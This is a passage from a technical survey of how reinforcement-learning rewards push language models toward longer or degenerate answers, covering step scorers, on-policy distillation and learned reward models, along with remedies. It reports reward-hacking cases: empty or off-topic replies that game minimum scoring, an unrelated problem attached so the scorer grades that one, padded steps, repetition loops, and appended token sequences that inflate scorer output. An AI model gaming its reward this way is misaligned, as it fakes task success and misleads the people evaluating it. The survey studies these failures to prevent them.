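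Cheng and colleagues partly blame the growing range of the sum, but switching to a minimum also changes which steps get credit. A test of different temperatures suggests that limiting the total matters more than singling out the worst step. At $T = 1$, the largest weight in the example above is only about five times the smallest, so the result is closer to an average than to a minimum. After 230 rounds of training at this temperature, Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 42.8%, compared with 38.6% before training and 45.6% with $T = 0.1$.

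To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could still sum the step scores but subtract a constant from each one. This would change only the value of an additional step.

### Rewards that favour fewer steps

Two research groups changed the value of an additional step by accident, and in both cases the number of steps fell to one.

Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline, the average step reward of the other answers, from each step's reward. If that average is 0.05, an answer with ten steps loses 0.5 and an answer with one step loses 0.05, even if their total rewards were equal before the subtraction. The model learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, so the scorer treated an entire solution as one step. A baseline computed over tokens, divided by the maximum length as in Dr. GRPO, avoided this.

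Rahman and colleagues got the same result with a reward that gives each of an answer's $K$ steps $1/K$ if it is right and $-1/K$ if it is wrong. They explain that a single step earns the full 1, while several steps dilute it. But $K$ right steps still add up to 1, so dilution alone would not matter. The difference comes from then subtracting the average reward over all steps in the group. For example, if a group contains two fully correct answers, one with a single step and one with ten, the eleven steps average 0.18. After the subtraction, the single-step answer totals +0.82 and the ten-step answer totals −0.82.

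These two cases are good evidence for the theory's claims about constants. A small penalty per step, with no change to the scorer, was enough to reduce the step count to its minimum. The cases also show that a model can change its number of steps without writing less text.

Minimum scoring favors short answers, because each added step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a low score, a 5-step answer avoids low scores 77% of the time, and a 20-step answer only 36% of the time. This may have contributed to the failure that ended the stable runs. At round 270 of a run whose only reward was the lowest step score, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step reward kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing.

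Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the scorer alone. They attribute it to the scorer rating each step using only the text so far, which means it cannot detect that no solution will follow a harmless opening. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

### Step inflation

Rahman and colleagues also observed growth in the other direction. Their scorer is a language model that writes an assessment of each step, marks the step right or wrong, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem, and compared several ways of turning the marks into a reward. All the runs used the same scorer, so differences in their step counts can be attributed to the reward formula.

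Training was stable when the reward was the verdict alone. The model averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for a model trained on right-or-wrong checks. When the fraction of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, both the reward and the number of steps climbed steadily, and accuracy was lower than with any of the other three reward formulas.

The solution that grew from 19 steps at round 80 to 39 at round 270 answers a question about number bases, and both versions reach the right result. The later one opens with "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used." and then introduces the two numbers in separate steps. So the model can inflate its step count without making an error. The reward uses an average, which extra easy steps can raise, so the cause here is not a positive sum.

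A third formula, instead of summing or averaging step scores, gives credit only to right steps in approved solutions and blame only to wrong steps in rejected ones. Without a penalty on steps, the step count still grew throughout training. Rahman and colleagues found that the scorer performs poorly on long solutions and marks few of their steps wrong. A long solution therefore receives almost no blame if it is rejected, but credit for nearly every step if it is approved. The lack of blame resembles the weak per-token penalty on long wrong answers under GRPO, although here it comes from errors in the scorer.

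Every solution had to contain one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Without these format checks, even the verdict-only reward failed. The model attached an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the scorer graded that one instead. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 rounds, while test accuracy fell to almost zero. The format checks stopped this but did not prevent the step count from doubling. Dropping the step fraction removed the incentive to inflate the count. Rahman and colleagues link the growth under the third formula to the lack of a step penalty, and they report that this formula had the best average of the four, 44.0%.

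Answers to the attached problems also grew longer and scored higher, even though the reward was a single verdict that gave no credit for additional steps. A rise in both length and reward therefore does not prove that the training signal rewards length.

### Clipping and differencing

Clip and Delta, two remedies from the theory section, keep the step scores but change how much an extra step can add to the total. Suppose Clip subtracts a threshold of 0.5 from each step score and then sets any positive result to zero. The four answers with 0, 5, 15 and 45 lines of filler from the earlier example then score 0, −2, −6 and −18, because sensible steps add nothing and each filler line subtracts 0.4. However, any useful step that scores below the threshold also lowers the total, so the model would score higher by leaving it out.

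Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. Gao and colleagues prove that when the trainer adds up these rewards from step $k$ to the end of a $K$-step answer, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$G_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_k + C & \text{if } k < K \\ C & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the reward for a correct final answer and $\alpha$ is the weight on step scores. The number of lines after a step now affects that step's return only through the final answer.

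However, the model still has a small incentive to continue. At any point, a filler line that scores 0.1 and does not affect correctness gets $0.1\alpha$ more credit than the final step would. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting the value of the previous state, which the model can no longer change. Delta subtracts the score of the next step instead. A filler line therefore lowers the reward of the step before it, but a return counted from the filler line onward does not include that loss.

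Delta therefore treats step scores as if the discount factor were 0. In the stopping model with μ = 0.01 and α = 1, length would still grow exponentially, but it would double only about every 69 units of training time, compared with every 0.7 units at a discount factor of 0.99.

### Repetition without summed scores

Long, repetitive answers can also take over when step scores are not summed. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with minimum scoring at double strength, plus right-or-wrong checks on a tenth of the problems. For 360 rounds, training went well, and wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones. At round 361, a few answers that the check marked right were highly repetitive or hit the length limit. Reward and accuracy had collapsed by round 365, within five gradient updates, one per round. Length and repetition kept rising until about round 380.

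Cheng and colleagues conclude that positive rewards for repetitive answers caused the collapse. The timing is consistent with this, and so is the length-mass argument from the section on update rules, since training pushes toward longer answers once long answers start to count as right. Their follow-up test is less clear, because training still collapsed when they gave repetitive answers a reward of 0 instead of 1. They attribute this to the model switching to near-synonyms, which a text-matching detector could not catch. That is plausible, but the test does not rule out another cause.

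The critic in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* repeated itself during training. It compares two responses and writes critiques before choosing one. It receives a reward of 1 for the right choice, plus a fixed bonus if a language model scores its critiques as similar enough to a human's. Repeating a critique cannot make the bonus larger, so repetition must have made the bonus more likely. The paper's remedy was to instruct the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Length and reward rose together, but the paper has no comparison run, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

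The paper's earlier reward, based on recall (the share of the human's points that the critic covered), shows the mechanism more clearly. If the human made four points, a critic that writes 4 critiques and matches three of the points has a recall of 0.75, while one that writes 20 and matches all four has a recall of 1. The later measure, F1, also counts the share of critiques that match, and gives these two critics 0.75 and 0.33. On 49 hand-labelled examples, recall had been the most accurate scoring method tested, at 94%, but this accuracy on ordinary critiques did not keep it reliable once training began to optimise it.

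### Do scorers prefer longer steps?

The length effects described so far come from the number of steps, but a scorer may also give a step a higher score because it has more words. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps by duplicating text or having a language model write wordier versions, without changing the steps' meaning. The longer versions consistently scored higher. Minimum scoring doesn't protect against this bias, because adding words to the lowest-scoring step could raise the whole answer's reward.

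Their correction trains a second network to estimate the part of a score that comes from length and style, and subtracts a penalty proportional to length. They tested it by using the scorer to choose among 16 Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers to each MATH-500 problem. The correction cut the average length of the chosen answers from 556 to 313 and raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2%. A length penalty alone cut the average length to 495 and left accuracy unchanged.

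Zheng and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either the original scorer or a corrected one. The corrected scorer led to shorter answers and higher accuracy. Any length penalty should shorten answers, so the accuracy gain is better evidence that the original scores had skewed training.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no such bias in two widely used open scorers, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Making solutions more or less wordy changed the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues looked at single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues rated whole solutions by their last or worst step.

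A score shift below 0.1 can still matter in training. If three answers in a group score 0.80 and a wordier one scores 0.85, GRPO's normalisation gives the wordier answer an advantage of +1.73. Such a bias has the most influence when the answers would otherwise score nearly the same.

Scorers can also reward added text that contains no reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token sequences that raise a flawed solution's score when appended to it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the average last-step score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The sequences were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork scorer was much less susceptible. For the Qwen scorer, they placed the tokens before the solution and used the lowest step score, which fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

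They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME with a scorer's output as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the increase to style. The higher reward did not reflect better mathematics, but the low accuracy does not show that training did harm, because these problems are very hard for such a small model.

The model produced elaborate but flawed reasoning when Skywork scored its steps, whereas with Qwen it avoided errors by writing as little as possible, much like the empty replies under Cheng and colleagues' minimum scoring. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for Skywork and the minimum step score for Qwen, so either the scorer or the way of combining scores could explain the difference.

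## Experiments with a teacher model that scores every token

In this section, a step is a token, and the scorer is a second language model. In on-policy distillation, a larger or better-trained teacher scores every token of the student's own answers. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which it could not get by copying the teacher's answers. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the open-weight models whose developers use the method.

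If $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far, the reward for the next token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. The reward is positive when the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does.

### An average reward that is never positive

Suppose the student is choosing between two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The rewards are +0.47 and −0.92. The student picks each token half the time, so its average reward is −0.22. In general,

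$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_t] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le 0$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. This version is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's choices, while the forward version averages over the teacher's.

The per-step mean reward μ is therefore at most zero, so the simple account in which every extra token adds reward does not apply. A negative μ should, if anything, produce termination bias. The highest possible total reward is zero, which a student gets by copying the teacher exactly, including where the teacher stops. A student that loops forever has missed this optimum, whereas the padded answers in the run by Gao and colleagues were moving toward the optimum of their own reward.

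### Repetition saturation

Students nevertheless often end up writing until they reach the length limit. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three student-teacher pairs on 13,000 mathematics problems. The students were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. At first, accuracy improved and repetition was rare, although the limit already cut off about half of the smaller student's answers and 23% of the larger one's.

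Then, within about 30 training steps, the truncation rate rose toward 100%. The share of highly repetitive answers rose from near zero to 30–60%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell sharply. An answer counted as highly repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compressed more than tenfold.

Luo and colleagues explain the jump as a feedback loop. The influence of repetitive text on an update depends on how often it occurs and how large its advantages are. While repetitive text is rare, it has little effect. Once it becomes more common, it contributes more to each update, which makes the student repeat itself even more in the next batch of answers.

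After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of all tokens and reportedly had 4 to 9 times the average advantage of other tokens. The advantage here is the token's reward, with no baseline subtracted. The paper describes the signals on repetitive text as positive, but if both averages were positive, the average over all tokens would be positive too, which contradicts the formula above. If both were negative, the ratio would mean that repetitive tokens had a lower average than other tokens. The reported ratio is possible if the averages were taken within each answer first, or if the probabilities used for sampling and for training differed slightly. The finding that repetitive tokens had a higher average advantage is more reliable than the ratio, because the overall average rose during the collapse, as it would if repetitive tokens brought a negative average closer to zero.

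### Are loops cheaper than ordinary text?

Negative rewards can still favour a longer answer if its tokens are penalised less. As an original illustration, not a published result, suppose the student receives a penalty of 0.1 per token for ordinary text and needs 200 more tokens to finish, for a total penalty of 20. If repetitive text is penalised 0.0004 per token, 7,000 tokens of it add up to 2.8. Even if starting the loop adds another 5, running to the length limit brings a total penalty of 7.8, which is less than the penalty for finishing the answer.

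Yu and colleagues measured a median divergence of 0.0004 in an answer that kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant." To test the effect of repetition directly, they took loops that student models had produced, built openings with different numbers of repetitions, and scored the same following tokens each time. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence 63-fold and made the teacher's predictions more certain. When the teacher had to continue from a student's loop, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. During training, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

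*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar case in which the student kept going after reaching a valid answer, and the teacher still gave the student's repeated "wait" a high probability.

Loops therefore incur little penalty, but this can encourage a student to start one only if the token that opens the loop gets credit for the low penalties that follow, which it doesn't in most of these experiments.

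### Credit for one token or for all that follow

Luo and colleagues give each token only its own reward. *GR-OPD* (2026) shows that the full gradient has two parts. One reduces the mismatch between student and teacher at the points the student currently reaches, and the other changes which points it reaches. The common update keeps only the first part, which is why *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) calls it a semi-gradient. The theory section's rule, which compares the reward still to come with the reward for stopping, therefore does not apply to this update.

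The stopping decision shows the difference. Let the student stop with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $p_T$, and assume that they agree on everything else at this point. With own-reward credit, the average push on the student's score for stopping is

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

This moves the student toward the teacher's stopping probability, however long the rest of the answer would be. If the student's stopping probability is $p = 0.05$ and the teacher's is $p_T = 0.01$, the push is −0.078, so stopping becomes less likely.

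If the update credits all later rewards, it also counts the mismatch that the student would accumulate by continuing. An average mismatch of $V$ adds $p(1-p)V$ to the push. Forty more tokens with a mismatch of 0.1 each give $V = 4$, which adds 0.19 and brings the total to +0.11. Full credit would therefore make stopping more likely in a case where the common update makes it less likely.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, prove that this extra term is never negative, so own-reward credit never pushes harder toward stopping than full credit does. Own-reward credit can still favour stopping if the teacher does. The gap between the two shrinks as the student becomes more like the teacher.

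Developers have a practical reason to leave out later rewards, since including them can make training updates noisier. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites worst-case limits on this noise, where $T$ is the answer's length. The limit grows with $T^2$ when each token is credited only with its own reward, but with $T^4$ when the update uses rewards from the whole answer. Doubling the length raises the first limit 4-fold and the second 16-fold.

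Full credit may not prevent loops either. A thousand repetitive tokens at 0.0004 each add only 0.4 to $V$, so the push toward stopping grows only slightly. The token that starts the loop would also get credit for the text after it, where each token adds little to $V$.

*SAVOR* (2026) describes a compromise called TOP-D, which gives each token its own reward plus the average reward of the tokens after it. This average does not grow with length, but tokens with rewards near zero can dilute it. In the example above, the 200 ordinary tokens average −0.1. Adding the 7,000 repetitive ones brings the average to about −0.003, so a student model could improve its score by finishing the answer and then repeating text.

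### Two end tokens for one decision

Under own-reward credit, the student's length depends on how likely the teacher is to stop at the same points. This comparison goes wrong if the two models end their answers with different tokens. Yang and colleagues found this mismatch between Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student that was only pretrained, and Qwen3-4B, a teacher further trained for conversation. The student ends with an end-of-text token, while the teacher assigns a higher probability to an end-of-turn token.

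For example, suppose the student gives its own end marker a probability of 80%, while the teacher gives that marker 0.1% and its own preferred end marker 90%. Both models would almost certainly stop here, but the student's end marker gets a reward of $\log(0.001/0.8)$, or −6.7. The student gives the teacher's end marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$, so it practically never samples that marker and cannot learn to use it. During training, the student's probability for its own end marker fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and answers grew toward the length limit.

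The researchers tried four fixes. Accepting either marker as a stop during generation made almost no difference, because it left the rewards unchanged. The other three aligned the models' stopping probabilities and kept answers much closer to the teacher's length. One of them treats both markers as a single action and adds their probabilities, which changes the reward in the example to +0.12. This fix also worked for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The two Gemma models officially recognise the same end markers but had learned to prefer different ones, so comparing their settings files would not have revealed the problem.

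These tests changed only how the runs handled stopping, so they are strong evidence that the mismatch is a cause. It is not the only cause. Even with the pooled stop action, answers from K2-Horizon-7B, another pretrained student, levelled off in length and then grew again late in training until almost all of them hit the limit. Llama and Gemma answers also lengthened for a while after the correction before shortening. Yang and colleagues think this may be partly due to the missing credit for later rewards.

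The mismatch is a poor explanation for the collapse in Luo and colleagues' runs. They had first fine-tuned their students on 33,000 complete solutions, which could have taught the students a suitable end token. Their runs were also stable for some time before the jump, whereas a mismatch penalises stopping from the first update.

### Loss of variety

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) links length growth to the reverse KL divergence itself. Reverse KL penalises a student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but penalises it little for leaving out other text the teacher might produce, so the student can concentrate on a few continuations. In the paper's long runs, the student's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, fell close to zero.

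The experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, varying the type of divergence and which model wrote the texts. The table shows average answer length on MATH-500, where answers were limited to 8,192 tokens.

| Training text | Divergence | Length with Qwen3-4B as teacher | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B as teacher | Length with Qwen3-8B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| student's | forward | 2,031 | 46.4% | 6,134 |
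| student's | reverse | 8,189 | 47.4% | 8,191 |
| teacher's | forward | 6,257 | 42.1% | 1,962 |
| teacher's | reverse | 7,951 | 43.5% | 7,669 |

Reverse KL brought the average output length close to the limit in every case. This happened even when the teacher wrote all the training text, so the growth in length did not require a feedback loop through the student's own answers. Accuracy was no lower than with forward KL, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

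Low entropy could cause long answers because a student that almost always picks the same next token is unlikely to leave a loop. Repetition could also cause low entropy, since it makes the next token easier to predict. A mixture with mostly forward KL kept entropy higher and length stable with little or no loss of accuracy, which supports the first explanation.

The end-token mismatch could also produce these results. Zhao and colleagues paired a pretrained Qwen3 student with conversational Qwen3 teachers, the same kind of pair in which Yang and colleagues found the mismatch. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so minimizing it directly raises the student's probability of producing the teacher's end token. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it barely affects an end token the student almost never produces.

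This explanation also fits the runs on texts of at most 128 tokens, which rarely reach the end of an answer. In those runs, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and text generated by the student, reverse KL led to shorter answers than forward KL (2,482 tokens against 3,876). Repeating the long runs with a pooled stop action would help separate the two explanations.

Training can collapse without a pretrained student or exact loops. In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) used a student and a teacher that both had conversational training. They trained the student on a fixed set of answers, some of which included a paragraph by the teacher. An average of 24 of 512 test answers hit the 4,096-token limit after two updates, and 184 did after eight. In an earlier run that also collapsed, most truncated answers were endless self-corrections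 rather than exact loops. Repetitive fresh samples could not have started the collapse, because the training answers were fixed.

### Answers the teacher favours before training

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, looked for warning signs before training by sorting the student's answers into ten groups by the teacher's average reward per token. With Qwen3-4B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as student, the highest-scoring groups contained the longest and most repetitive answers, and almost none were correct. With a different teacher-student pair, the high-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct, and training raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%.

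After training, 99.4% of the Qwen3 student's answers reached the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers reached the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. So a teacher that rarely starts loops can still give high scores to a student's loops.

Cui and colleagues point out that when most advantages are negative, training mainly lowers probabilities, and it lowers them less where the advantage is closer to zero. Repetitive text can then become more likely without earning a positive reward. However, ranking answers by advantage does not fully explain the collapse, because the update credits individual tokens rather than whole answers. Averaging over tokens also favours long loops, through the dilution described earlier.

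They then excluded truncated answers from the update. The student recovered from the early signs of collapse, and its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems reached 13.2%, compared with 10.2% without the exclusion, even though only about 10% of its answers still contributed to training. The end-token mismatch alone would not predict this recovery, because excluding truncated answers does not remove a penalty on the end tokens of finished ones. A student already fine-tuned on complete solutions did not collapse and reached 16.4%, though it was also better to begin with.

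### Remedies and larger models

Luo and colleagues combined two remedies. The first, mixture distillation, pairs the student's answers to each prompt with a complete, high-quality solution, which the student learns to imitate through ordinary supervised training. The second penalizes the student for moving away from a reference model, such as its own version from the start of training.

Together, the penalty and the solutions raised the smaller student's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 28.9% to 36.1%. The paper gives this as an average improvement of 7.2%, but the gain is in percentage points and is for the smaller student only. The larger student gained 3.8 points, from 43.8% to 47.6%. In a separate test on the smaller student, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. Some of the improvement may come from the student learning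 mathematics from the solutions, since fine-tuning it on solutions without any distillation gave 31.9%.

The same failure occurs in larger models. In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) distilled SU-01, a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, into students with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Without any remedy, truncation and repetition rose in the 30- and 35-billion-parameter students, the two whose training the paper describes in detail. One answer repeated the same self-check 972 times after reaching the right result.

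Removing the reward from end tokens slowed this growth, but truncation still rose sharply late in training. In the stopping example above, this change would reduce the push against stopping from −0.078 to −0.002. A small push remains because the teacher still assigns a slightly higher probability to continuing than the student does.

A penalty for moving away from the initial student worked better and cut truncation to nearly zero. It raised one student's score on a benchmark of mathematical proofs from 21.7 to 38.5, and combining it with the end-token change raised the score to 44.5. Some extra length was useful here, because the same combination reached only 38.8 when training answers were capped at about 6,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

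Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller student on fresh answers for 100 steps. Neither removing the reward from end tokens nor penalising distance from the initial model made the student both stop reliably and answer more accurately.

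## Experiments with learned judges of whole answers

In this section, a step is a token, and a learned judge gives each finished answer a single score. Although rewards aren't summed over tokens, a model can still raise its reward by writing more if the judge tends to score longer answers higher.

### From pairwise choices to a score

The usual judge is a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that turns an answer into one number. To train it on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

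$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $R$ is the score. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a second model using this score as the reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from that model's original behaviour.

The formula has no term for length, so the preference for longer answers has to come from the data. If people chose the longer answer in most pairs, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone.

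Suppose the score is $R = q + bT$, where $q$ is quality, $T$ is length and $b$ is the slope. Adding a token without changing quality then raises the score by $b$, so $b$ plays the role of μ in the theory section's stopping model.

Unlike in this formula, a real reward model's score need not rise with length at a constant rate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the slope flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Even where longer answers score higher, they may simply be better, so lengthening a particular answer might not raise its score. Training can still find the kinds of added text that the judge does reward.

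### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful. For each set, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it.

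| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer. A slight imbalance towards longer answers in the data had led to a strong correlation between length and score. The reward model learned little from most pairs. The pairs it ranked with confidence mostly favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were pairs where it chose the longer answer but people preferred the shorter one.

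The last row comes from sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparable answers, because lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. A run with a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model had more overlap and gave 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more.

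The paper doesn't estimate how weak the usual penalty is, but these figures allow a rough calculation. The WebGPT reward rose by 0.82 while answers grew by 130 tokens, or about 0.006 per token. Training to the optimum would multiply each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With the paper's value of 0.04, this factor would be $e^{15}$, or about three million, times larger for an answer 100 tokens longer but otherwise equal. Tripling $\beta$ cuts this to about 150. Real runs stop long before the optimum, but a stronger penalty still led to shorter answers. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, and the reward rose by only 0.20.

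### Training on length alone

They then dropped the learned judge and rewarded only length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{T}{T^*} - 1\right|$$

The target $T^*$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the results with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset. Each cell shows the share of comparisons won and the average length in tokens.

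| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without the penalty for leaving the original model | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about four points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. On this test, a judge trained on thousands of preferences did no better than a comparison based on length alone.

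Singhal and colleagues warn that the annotators may favour longer answers, so the wins in both rows could be due to length. The last row is evidence that length isn't the full explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest untrained answers were longer than those from the length-only run, yet they won only about half the time, so the length reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty steered the model away from repetition and toward more descriptive answers. Since no people judged these outputs, the experiment can't establish that either kind of training made the answers more useful.

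The WebGPT column also shows fairly clear length drift. Ordinary training produced answers 112 tokens longer than the length-only run did, but its win rate was only two percentage points higher, which is within the margin of error. The length-only run could not drift in the same way because its reward falls once an answer exceeds the target length.

Balancing the preference data gave mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length but left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The method worked on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary PPO policy's in 57% of comparisons.

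### Splitting the score in two

*ODIN* (2024) leaves the data alone and changes the reward model. Two output layers read the same internal representation and produce a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict the human choices, while an extra loss term pulls them apart:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, T)\big| - \rho(r^L, T)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length and the length score toward perfect correlation. Another term keeps the two layers' weights at right angles. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on quality alone.

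The researchers trained the reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons. *ODIN* reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They also compared policies trained with PPO and with a variant of REINFORCE. At equal answer lengths, GPT-4 rated the policies trained with *ODIN* above those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when training with the ordinary model could also use a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the *ODIN* policies.

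The judge still favored longer answers despite the zero correlation. Its quality score matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. One possible reason is that *ODIN* measures correlation across a batch that mixes prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length over the whole batch and still rise with length among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that people and group-based training methods compare.

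Later re-runs were less favourable. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Bu and colleagues repeated *ODIN* on WebGPT, the *ODIN* policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary one and lost 31%. Its answers were also shorter, at 206 tokens against 261, so this test did not match lengths as the original had. In a second re-run, the trained policy ended up worse than the model it started from, which suggests that the training had failed.

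That second re-run was a comparison for the method in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026). Kim, Oh and Lee rewrite an answer to be longer or shorter while keeping its meaning, and check whether the reward model's ranking reverses. If more than half of the rewrites reverse it, they treat the original ranking as driven by length and retrain on corrected pairs. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised a length-adjusted win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% with shorter outputs, though the tests covered only one family of small models and the results had no error estimates.

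### Length bias in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each school-level maths problem, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right one of about 171, and had a language model expand the right one to about 477. An unbiased judge should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is original or expanded. The last column applies a correction described below.

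| Reward model | Concise right answer ranked first | Wordy right answer ranked first | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model shows the familiar bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually ranked the right answer higher when that answer was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

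The overcorrection does not occur on every kind of prompt. On a broad benchmark, the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Lamparth and colleagues also compared 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions, and among answers to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. These are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, but the older DeBERTa model's correlation was only 0.17 on the same test. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from different prompts and answers.

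To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a "length direction". Removing the part of each activation that lies along this direction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. Average accuracy on the broad benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Where the pressure goes next

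Fixing one bias in the score, such as a preference for length, shifts the training pressure to another feature that the judge rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution."

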